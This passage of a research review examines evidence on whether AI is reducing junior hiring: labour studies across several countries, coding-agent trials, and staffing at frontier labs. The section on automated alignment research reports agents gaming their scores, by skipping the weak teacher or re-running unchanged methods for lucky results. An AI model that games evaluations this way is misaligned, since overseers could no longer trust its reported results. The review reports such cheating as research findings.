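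The two studies also define adoption differently, so both results could be right. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts for AI specialists are a good guide to the use of ordinary chatbots. Hosseini and Lichtinger accept that their measure misses "silent" adoption, where employees use AI without the firm formally deciding to adopt it. Encouraging staff to try a chatbot is a small step, and 85% of Danish users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Recruiting someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI is a bigger commitment and seems more likely to go with plans for a smaller junior staff.

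### French hiring has fallen much more than headcount

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, a study that France's central bank published in October, looked at hires and departures separately. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main figures, which cover people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts:

| Change from November 2022 to March 2026 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
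|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Endings of permanent contracts | −23% | −6% |

When hires and departures fall by similar amounts, employment may hardly change, even though graduates looking for a first job face a large drop in openings. For example, in a field with 100 young workers, employers might hire 30 and lose 30 in a normal year. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, employers hire about 22 people and lose about 23. Employment falls by one or two, but there are about eight fewer openings for newcomers.

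The newspaper also reports about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in exposed occupations. It would be wrong to blame AI for all of them, since hiring also fell in the least exposed occupations. If the 75,000 represents the full 28% fall, a 7.5% fall would have meant about 20,000 fewer hires, leaving about 55,000 specific to exposed work. Some of those 55,000 may not be lost jobs, because employers unsure about the future can offer young people fixed-term contracts instead of permanent ones.

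Bergeaud and colleagues also found that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use didn't differ significantly from that at other firms. That total includes staff of all ages, so a firm could employ fewer junior staff while its total stayed the same. The hiring figures cover young people but compare occupations rather than firms, so they don't show that the firms using AI were the ones that cut back.

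The French exposure scores come from a language model, which rated how well AI could do the tasks in the public employment service's register of occupations. The ratings accounted for the expertise required and the need for physical presence or human contact. Translators, journalists and financial analysts scored among the most exposed.

The best French evidence on programmers comes from Insee, the national statistics office. Insee (2026) reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, apparently mostly affecting young entrants, while the sector's output has risen. Weak demand is therefore an unlikely explanation. AI could be the reason, but so could earlier over-hiring, since an overstaffed company can often grow for a while with fewer people.

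### The American occupational mix has barely changed

The Budget Lab at Yale has looked for a much larger effect. Its researchers tracked the share of American workers in each occupation, reasoning that large-scale automation should shrink the share in the jobs most at risk. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, reports that these shares were broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, through August 2025.

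This result is compatible with the payroll study, though some people cite it as counterevidence. In ADP's records, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew only slightly more slowly than total employment, so its share of all jobs fell by less than one percentage point. Young workers are a small part of the workforce, and hiring a 45-year-old accountant instead of a 23-year-old one doesn't change the occupational mix. The Yale tracking is good evidence that AI hadn't caused mass job losses by mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about who gets the junior jobs.

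Studies of narrower groups find larger changes. Crane and Soto, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, find that employment growth among computer programmers has been roughly three percentage points lower since ChatGPT than before it, even after accounting for changes in the industries that employ them. That makes a slump in the technology sector a less convincing explanation, though the figure covers programmers of every age.

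### Weak economies in Sweden and Canada

In Sweden, Lodefalk and co-authors (2026) compared occupations within the same employers. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT's release, while employment of workers over 50 has risen slightly. The closest American figure is about as small. It comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2026 estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations, with firm controls. Comparisons within the same employer seem to give a smaller gap than the 19% headline figure.

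The Swedish team also separated the number of job adverts from who gets hired. In its press release *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their first job* (2026), Örebro University attributes the overall fall in adverts mainly to a weaker economy and says that younger people are losing out to older ones for the remaining jobs. Like the American payroll study, though, the Swedish one relies on exposure scores.

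Statistics Canada is more sceptical. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on the agency's November 2026 study. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must be holding back young Canadians. AI could still have an additional effect, which would have to be measured by comparing the most and least exposed occupations. In France, hiring fell in both groups, but much further in the most exposed.

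Technology workers may be an exception to the Canadian pattern. *Note de l'emploi août 2026* (2026), from the Institut du Québec, a research institute, finds that young IT workers have lost jobs since ChatGPT's release and that new graduates face a particularly difficult job market. The institute says it can't establish that AI is the cause.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't rival estimates of one number.

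| Study | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US online profiles and adverts, 2015–2025 | Junior employment at firms recruiting AI integrators, against other firms | About 9% lower after six quarters |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and job records, to December 2024 | Early-career employment at workplaces encouraging chatbots, against others | No difference |
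| Budget Lab at Yale | US workers, to August 2025 | Share of workers in each occupation | Broadly stable |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | French hiring records, to March 2026 | Permanent hires aged 21–29, by exposure | Down 28% in the most exposed jobs, 7.5% in the least |
| Lodefalk | Swedish adverts and job records | Employment aged 22–25 within employers, by exposure | About 5.5% lower in highly exposed jobs |
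| Statistics Canada | Published November 2026 | Youth hiring, by exposure | Also down where exposure is low |

Differences in job protection explain less than one might think. Permanent employees are harder to dismiss in France than in the United States, so French employers who want fewer juniors have good reason to stop hiring them rather than dismiss them. But American employers, who can dismiss people cheaply, have also cut back mainly by hiring less. Danish hiring and firing costs are about as low as American ones, according to Humlum and Vestergaard, yet AI adoption made no difference in Denmark. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) compared workforce data from the United States and the European Union and found that early-career employment had shrunk since 2022 in both, with larger relative falls in more exposed groups.

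The gap between possible and actual use of AI probably matters more. In a central bank survey of some 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais found that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees reported using generative AI in early 2026, but mainly in support functions. A translator's job may have a high exposure score at a company where only the marketing department uses AI. In June 2026, the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) still described adoption by firms as modest and concluded that existing studies couldn't determine AI's total effect on employment.

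The Danish records also end 15 months before the French ones, and AI systems improved a great deal in between, so a study of Danish workplaces in 2026 might find an effect that was absent in 2024. Such a study would be harder to carry out, because most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbots in some form by the end of 2024, leaving few non-users for comparison.

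## Experiments and usage data on AI doing junior technical work

Hiring records can't show how AI changes the work inside a team. There is good evidence for one part of the usual account, that AI now does much of the coding and experiment-running that employers used to give juniors. The other part, that experienced people get more out of AI than beginners do, is much less certain, and most trials before 2025 found that beginners gained more.

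### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and takes many steps between instructions. About 235,000 people used it in these sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. For these users, the AI now does most of the detailed coding work that beginners usually start on.

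The researchers had Claude rate each user's expertise from the transcript on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave instructions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. The rating reflects expertise in the task, regardless of seniority. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

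Claude also judged whether each session succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests. The rates below come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
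| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the benefit comes from a working grasp of the problem, since experts did only slightly better than intermediates. Formal background made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. These results count against the idea that AI rewards years of experience, because a new graduate who knows her research problem well could rate as an expert.

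Experts also got more work from each prompt, typically 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Much of that difference seems to come from the kinds of task experts take on. With controls for task, occupation and model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

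Even these figures may be too high, because Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript. If Claude keeps correcting the user, the user will probably look inexpert and the session unsuccessful.

### What Anthropic's staff delegate

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. More than half used it every day for debugging. Respondents tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, including throwaway research code, and kept high-level design and anything that required "taste" for themselves. Usage records show that the pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra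 experiments.

The delegated tasks look a lot like a junior employee's first few months of work. But more than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. The staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done without it, so that part didn't replace anyone.

Some interviewees said they now went to Claude first with questions they once asked colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that juniors asked for help less often, but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their team collaborated. Several worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's output. Another senior engineer felt fairly safe, having learned to program "the hard way", but expected that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving.

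The respondents were volunteers, their answers weren't anonymous, and their employer makes the tool. Their productivity figures are guesses based partly on memory. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so staff can probably delegate more work now.

### Trials by level of experience

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, summarise the older trials. Peng and colleagues found that developers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished a set task 55.5% faster, and that novices benefited more. Cui and colleagues found that AI raised output by about 27% at large software companies, again with bigger gains for less experienced developers. Trials in call centres, consulting and writing mostly showed the same pattern.

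METR's 2025 trial tested experienced developers rather than juniors. According to its abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

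METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though neither result is clearly different from zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR therefore considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view, since developers were most likely to withhold such tasks.

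Developers in the second trial had a median of ten years' experience. The two trials suggest that AI has become more useful to experienced people, but can't show whether it helps them more than it helps beginners.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 productivity studies and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. Participants' experience didn't significantly explain why results varied, although 14 studies could easily miss a real difference. Setting mattered more, with average gains of 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory figure was clearly above zero. The studies date from 2022 to 2025, so few of them could have tested agents as capable as today's. The trials don't support the claim that senior developers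 gain more from AI, and there is hardly any trial evidence either way for current agents.

### Whether people learn less when AI does the work

Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half the developers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Anthropic reports that the largest gap was on debugging questions. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

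Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Participants who handed over the whole task finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Those who generated code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups were small, and because people chose their own approach, the higher scores may partly reflect greater skill or curiosity. The trial is good evidence about learning an unfamiliar tool, but only indirect evidence about people starting a career, since over half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

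The evidence on students is less alarming. Across ten studies with 1,069 participants, Maier and colleagues found that students who had learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher when they could also use it in the exam. When the exam barred AI, they did about as well as students who had learned without it. In an experiment by Bassner and colleagues, described in *Knowledge Markers* (2026), students with AI got better exercise scores but learned no more, even when the AI was a tutor that gave advice without revealing the solution.

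On average, then, these students didn't learn less, but the average may hide differences between them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except among those linked to elite contest rosters. This doesn't prove that AI held them back, because struggling programmers may rely on AI more. But it suggests a problem for employers, who may see equally good AI-assisted projects from two applicants when only one understands the code.

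### Agents running alignment experiments

AI agents can now do some alignment research from the idea to the result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

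(strong model after training − weak teacher) / (best the strong model could do − weak teacher)

Two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, at about $22 an hour. On mathematics and coding tasks they hadn't worked on, their best method scored 0.94 and 0.47, respectively. But the method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

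Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). For each problem, five agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. They also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. People contributed ideas for seven of the problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

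The comparison is biased towards the agents, because they could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts while the people couldn't revise their ideas. It is harder to discount the finding that agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that picked their own direction. On these problems, the agents both chose the experiments and carried them out. Many people expect AI to take over only the research contributor's job of carrying out experiments and leave the choice of experiments to research leads.

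People still chose the problems, decided how to measure success, set the rules against cheating and had to consider whether the scores were real. In the weak-to-strong project, one agent found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

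In both projects, agents could use a single score to judge whether an idea had worked, but much of alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that reviewers could miss an automated researcher's mistakes on tasks that are hard to supervise. Anthropic expects the main constraint to move from proposing and running experiments to designing good evaluations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) offers some support for this, because people still played a pivotal role when the task was to create a benchmark, especially in coming up with ideas. Agents seem to need little guidance to improve a given score, but much more to decide what should be measured.

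Beginners may still have a role in this work. The weak-to-strong study came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Chen was also a fellow, so some relative newcomers to safety research are designing these experiments and checking the results.

Anthropic has also asked its staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. According to the April 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 people thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The weaknesses they named included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, research taste and checking its own work.

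The evidence for this is thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's similar conclusion about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The April system card reports that technical staff felt about four times as productive with the model, but estimates that overall research progress rose less than twofold, partly because experiments need computing power as well as people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details, including what staff were asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, still rates that model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

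### A junior with AI or a senior with agents

AI can make juniors more productive and still reduce employers' demand for them, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model. Trials measure how much faster AI makes each person, but an employer wants to know the cheapest way to get the next piece of work done.

Suppose a team needs 30 tasks finished each month. Its senior engineer can do 20. A junior can do eight but takes up time the senior could have used to do three, so each junior adds five. The team needs the senior and two juniors.

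Now suppose AI raises everyone's output by half. Each junior completes 12 tasks but takes up time in which the senior could have done 4.5, so each junior adds 7.5, which is 50% more than before. But the senior can now do all 30 tasks alone by directing agents, so the team doesn't need a junior. If the team had 45 useful tasks to do, it would still want both juniors.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much more work the team wants and can pay for. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, so few employers would hire someone for work an agent can do reliably. But one person can direct and check only so many agents, and a team at that limit may need another person. If AI also answers most of a junior's questions, as some Anthropic staff described, juniors take up less of the senior's time and become better hires.

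The tasks left for juniors may also get harder. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment with 40 sales agents in which AI filtered out uninterested customers. Less skilled agents took longer because the remaining cases were more difficult. Juniors on a research team could slow down for the same reason if AI takes over the simple experiments. A trial in which everyone does the same task would not detect this effect.

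No experiment has compared a junior using AI with a senior directing several agents on the same budget, and no one has given agents to randomly chosen teams and tracked whom they hired afterwards. The effect of AI use on a beginner's skills over several years is unknown, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) is so far a proposal for how to study it. Even a senior's gain from AI is becoming hard to measure. METR found that its time records were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, and some developers no longer wanted to work without AI even when METR paid them to.

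## Whom technology companies and frontier labs have hired

Staff profiles and company records are more direct evidence of whom employers hire than experiments are. Large American technology companies hire far fewer new graduates than they did in 2019, and new graduates make up a much smaller share of their hires. The junior share of technical hires has also fallen sharply at Anthropic, the frontier lab with the most detailed figures. But Anthropic has grown so fast that it probably employs more junior technical staff than it did in early 2025.

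### New graduates at large technology companies

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, has a database on the careers of more than 650 million people. Its *State of Talent Report* (2026) compares recent hiring with hiring in 2019 at 12 large companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and at early-stage start-ups backed by leading investors.

| Hiring (2019 = 100) | 12 large companies | Early-stage start-ups |
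|---|---|---|
| All staff | 75 | 96 |
| Engineers | 89 | 107 |
| New graduates | about 35 | about 24 |

New-graduate hiring at the large companies fell by about 65% while their total hiring fell by 25%, so the new-graduate share of hires more than halved. At the start-ups, where total hiring has almost recovered, that share fell by about three quarters. Engineers rose from 46% to 55% of hires at the large companies, because these companies cut back much more on designers, product managers and marketers. The shortage of openings therefore affects beginners much more than it affects engineers in general.

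New graduates made up only 15% of hires at big technology companies before the pandemic, according to an earlier SignalFire report cited by Fortune (2025), and make up 7% now, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. The earlier SignalFire report found that new-graduate hiring had fallen by over 50% since 2019, while the 2026 report's figure is 65%. Because the earlier report covered 15 companies and the 2026 report covers 12, the difference between the two figures is a poor guide to what happened in the year between the reports.

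Gergely Orosz (2026), in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2*, uses figures from Live Data Technologies, a workforce data company, to show that intern intakes at several dozen large American technology companies have shrunk since 2022. Orosz also reports that people who had graduated less than a year earlier made up one in ten engineering hires at larger companies in 2025, down from nearly three in ten in 2023. The 2023 share may have been unusually high because companies had just cut hiring sharply, and graduates who had accepted offers before the cuts would have made up more of the smaller total. Graduates of the top 20 computer science universities also take a growing share of the remaining places, which suggests that other candidates now face a higher hiring standard.

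Neither source gives figures for junior staff at frontier labs. SignalFire covers six labs but breaks down their staff only by function, such as 5.1% in finance. Live Data looked only at public companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why graduate hiring fell

SignalFire measures from 2019 because it was the last typical year before the pandemic, its head of research, Asher Bantock, told IT Brew (*‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard*). This keeps the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 out of the baseline, but any cause that arose after 2019 could explain the fall. SignalFire has also changed which causes it emphasizes. In 2025, it considered the end of cheap money and the correction after years of over-hiring a major driver, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs*.

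The 2026 report gives AI a larger role. It argues that experienced engineers now produce code so quickly that reviewing it has become the bottleneck, and that juniors can slow a team down by adding more code to review. SignalFire doesn't test this against other explanations. Bantock says engineering has held up so well because more productive engineers always have more work to move on to, but that alone doesn't explain why graduate hiring fell so much further.

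SignalFire also notes that there are more experienced candidates per opening than at any time in the past decade. Employers could therefore fill their vacancies without training anyone, whether or not they use AI. But Orosz (2026) spoke to more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers for *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, and many managers said they couldn't find suitable senior engineers, while experienced applicants complained that nobody replied to them. This weakens the explanation, because a large supply of experienced candidates doesn't help employers much if they can't pick out the good ones.

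Data from Pave, which sells software for managing pay, show an even steeper change in the age of staff. Burleigh (2026), in *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent*, reports that the share of staff aged 21 to 25 at large public technology companies fell from 15% in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025, while the average age rose from 34.3 to 39.4. That is hard to believe if the companies stayed the same, because their staff would have aged by only about 2.6 years even if nobody had joined or left. Some of the change may come from a different mix of companies in Pave's data. The changes at large private companies are much more plausible, with the young share falling from 9.3% to 6.8% and the average age rising by 1.5 years.

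### Employers that still recruit beginners

Amazon is the most prominent apparent exception. Hale (2026) reports in *They come in with an energy and excitement* that the company planned to take on 11,000 interns and junior staff in 2026, after cutting 16,000 jobs earlier in the year. It is impossible to tell whether this was an increase without the intake for previous years. Interns also leave after a few months unless the company offers them a permanent job. Amazon is one of SignalFire's 12 large companies, and a group that has cut graduate hiring by 65% can still take on thousands of people.

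There have been some signs of a recovery. In *Tech jobs market 2025, part 3*, Orosz (2025) cites recruitment platforms that reported a rebound in junior hiring. IntuitionLabs cites a spring 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, in which employers expected to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026 than from the year before. The survey covers hiring plans across the whole economy, so technology companies could still be cutting back. But IntuitionLabs also cites a report by the software companies SAP SuccessFactors and Findem, which found that entry-level openings fell by 35% in a single year.

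### Start-ups built around AI

New companies should be a good place to look for AI's effect on hiring, because they have no existing staff to protect and no over-hiring to correct. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared start-ups built around AI with other start-ups of the same age and industry. The sample included nearly 2,900 companies from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, and a much larger set of venture-funded companies.

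The AI-native companies were on average 25% smaller than other start-ups, and the entry-level share of their staff was about 15% lower. A company with both differences would have about 36% fewer entry-level workers (0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.64 of the usual number), not 15% fewer, as Burleigh describes it. The senior share was about 20% higher, and more of the staff came from prestigious universities and employers.

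Kim and Koning think AI has this effect partly by changing how people work inside the company, but they also emphasize the company's product. If customers buy software that does the analysis, the start-up doesn't need a team of analysts. That would reduce junior jobs even at a start-up whose own staff hardly used AI. The comparison can't rule out the simpler explanation that AI products are hard to build and founders want specialists. It also doesn't show a fall over time.

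Even if teams get smaller, more start-ups could keep the total number of jobs from falling. Gupta and a colleague at the University of North Carolina found that new companies made up for the jobs lost at established ones exposed to generative AI. Total employment didn't change, but it shifted towards senior roles.

### Anthropic's own staff figures

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its own workforce. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the main results. Since early 2025, the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. Junior postings dropped especially sharply after December 2025. By April 2026, engineering and research teams were putting less emphasis on hiring for lower-level technical positions.

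These are shares of a company that tripled in size within a year. Over the period, technical staff also slipped from 61% to 56% of the workforce, because Anthropic was hiring even faster in sales, finance and recruiting. If all these changes cover roughly the same months, the number of junior technical staff grew by a factor of

3 × (56/61) × (14/21) ≈ 1.8

So Anthropic had roughly 80% more junior technical staff at the end than at the start. This is easy to miss in the press coverage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the second result as a drop in headcount "from about 21% to 14%", which sounds as if the company had shrunk.

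Anthropic attributes the change to AI, and it has better evidence than an outside researcher could get. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) that Anthropic's study combined employment records, data on AI use, hiring scorecards, surveys and 17 interviews. Junior headcount grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. One of the clearest changes was among performance engineers, who make software run faster. One interviewee said that Claude had almost overnight changed the kind of people the team needed.

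In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. They didn't necessarily mean that they were hiring fewer juniors, and managers of fast-growing teams may have meant only that their teams would have grown faster without AI. Most managers said AI had led them to look for different skills. This may matter more to applicants, since a team can stop considering most beginners without hiring fewer people.

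Rapid growth is the main competing explanation. A company that triples in a year needs people who can run large computing systems and lead new teams from the start, and few of its experienced staff have time to train beginners. Anthropic might therefore have hired a smaller share of juniors even without AI. Junior staff grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for complex work, which is some evidence against this explanation, but beginners may also struggle most in those roles.

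Anthropic also sells the agents that it credits with the change. Bot Mutiny, relaying an article in the Guardian, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of a study published shortly before an expected stock-market listing. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to be careful with its explanation, but a weaker reason to doubt the shares, which come from employment records and which the company had little need to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures to protect staff, such as moving people into new roles, don't "directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

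### Anthropic's engineers on LinkedIn

In June 2026, Sebastian Cuadros, talent lead at the recruitment company Fonzi AI, collected the LinkedIn profiles of people who listed Anthropic as their current employer. According to a summary of his analysis on the website BestHub, he narrowed 5,306 profiles down to 1,680 in engineering positions. These engineers had a median of 12.2 years of previous experience, and the middle half had between 8.8 and 16.5 years. Of the 1,680, 172 (10%) had under six years, including 50 (3%) who had under three.

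These figures cover the engineers working at Anthropic at one point in time, rather than everyone it hired over a period. According to BestHub, the engineers had been there for a median of ten months, and 53% had joined within the past year, so the figures mostly describe whom Anthropic hired in 2025 and 2026. They can't show whether Anthropic used to hire less experienced people, because Cuadros has no earlier snapshot to compare them with.

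Anthropic's "junior" category seems to be broader than entry-level. It refers to job level and includes 14% of technical staff, while only 3% of Anthropic's engineers on LinkedIn had under three years of experience. Either many of the juniors have already worked for several years, or most of the company's beginners are in technical jobs that Cuadros left out. In the first case, beginners make up less than 9% of recent technical hires.

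Anthropic's percentages show only that the junior share of hires fell, but the number of junior hires has more likely fallen than risen too, especially since junior postings dropped at the end of 2025. Anthropic says its technical hiring kept growing, but it would have had to triple to make up for the fall in the junior share from 27% to 9%. In Cuadros's profile data, 686 engineers joined in 2025 and 455 in roughly the first half of 2026, a pace perhaps 40% faster. The increase since early 2025 would be larger, because hiring was probably slower then than later that year.

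Cuadros also looked at how the 172 people with under six years of experience were hired. Some came through internships or from trading firms, which compete with technology companies for strong young programmers. Ten of the 172, or about 6%, had links to MATS, Redwood Research, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI, where MATS began) or the Alignment Research Center (ARC, a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research). Those ten are about 0.6% of the engineers in the sample.

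Cuadros's sample probably leaves out many researchers, so it doesn't show that safety training rarely leads to a job at Anthropic. If 56% of the people behind the 5,306 profiles have technical jobs, Anthropic has about 3,000 technical staff, and the 1,680 engineers in the sample are little more than half of them. Anthropic's recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world* says that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, compared with about 14% of Cuadros's sample. Alignment researchers are more likely to be missing from the sample than infrastructure engineers are, and 40% of the sample had a background in infrastructure such as databases and distributed systems.

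But the filter can't fully explain the difference between the two PhD figures. For both to be right, about 97% of the technical staff outside the sample would need a doctorate. Anthropic's "about half" may be out of date, or some people may leave the degree off their profile. The recruiter's LinkedIn scrape is good enough to show that Anthropic's engineers are mostly very experienced, but it is a poor source on the company's alignment researchers. It also leaves out current Anthropic Fellows unless they list Anthropic as their employer and describe themselves as engineers.

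### Beginner intakes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There seem to be no comparable staff figures for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI does advertise full-time jobs in research, engineering and product development for people with zero to three years of experience on its *Emerging Talent* page, along with internships and residencies. Recent graduates and self-taught programmers can both apply.

The research jobs are much harder to qualify for than "zero to three years" of experience might suggest. OpenAI has advertised for a small group of undergraduates and recent graduates who have done well in elite competitions, particularly in mathematics or programming. Applicants need almost no work experience, but very few graduates have such competition results. Those OpenAI selects become full-time research scientists or engineers and start with a month of intensive training.

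According to OpenAI's *Residency 2026* advert, residents spend six months in a research team with a senior mentor. OpenAI looks for people who learn quickly and have original ideas. The residency is much like a fellowship, except that residents are full-time employees. As with fellowships, some residents may have years of experience in other fields.

OpenAI also advertised a 15-week paid internship for autumn 2026 to build features for ChatGPT and its API. The job is technical and meant for beginners, but the work is product engineering, with safety as one of several requirements. Someone who wants to do alignment research might learn a lot from it without getting any research experience.

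When experienced researchers are scarce and expensive, training a few promising beginners can make commercial sense for a lab, even if AI does much of the routine work. In 2025, Meta was offering enormous pay packages to recruit established researchers from its rivals, and *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) described the residency as part of OpenAI's response.

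These programmes show that frontier labs haven't stopped hiring beginners. But OpenAI doesn't say how many people it takes or how many apply, so outsiders can't tell whether the intakes are growing. Orosz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together account for 51% of requests for company-specific coaching at interviewing.io, which helps engineers prepare for job interviews. People who pay for coaching aren't typical applicants, and many probably have years of experience, but the figure suggests that beginners face a lot of competition at both labs.

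## What job adverts at safety organisations and labs ask for

Few advertised AI safety jobs are open to beginners, going by their stated requirements. This seems to have been true since at least 2023, and there is hardly any evidence that adverts for beginners were ever common. Adverts are an imperfect guide to who gets hired, because employers fill some jobs without advertising them and don't always insist on the experience they ask for.

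### 69 open jobs in June 2026

On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot collected the open jobs at eight safety organisations directly from their recruitment software. Of the 69 jobs, 6% were open to early-career applicants and 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eleven stated a minimum level of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

AIS Hiring Snapshot classifies roles mainly by job title, but it also counts a role as open to beginners if the stated minimum is two years of experience or less. According to its *Method & limitations* (2026), words such as "senior", "staff", "lead", "manager" and "founding" make a role senior, while a plain "Research Engineer" stays unclassified. A program finds the minimum by taking the smallest number of years of experience in each description.

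Both rules can misclassify jobs. An office manager counts as senior, for example. Using the smallest number of years can also mislead when an employer lists several. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* advert lists at least two years of experience in AI safety and at least four in research engineering. OpenAI isn't in the sample, but the program would class this job as open to beginners.

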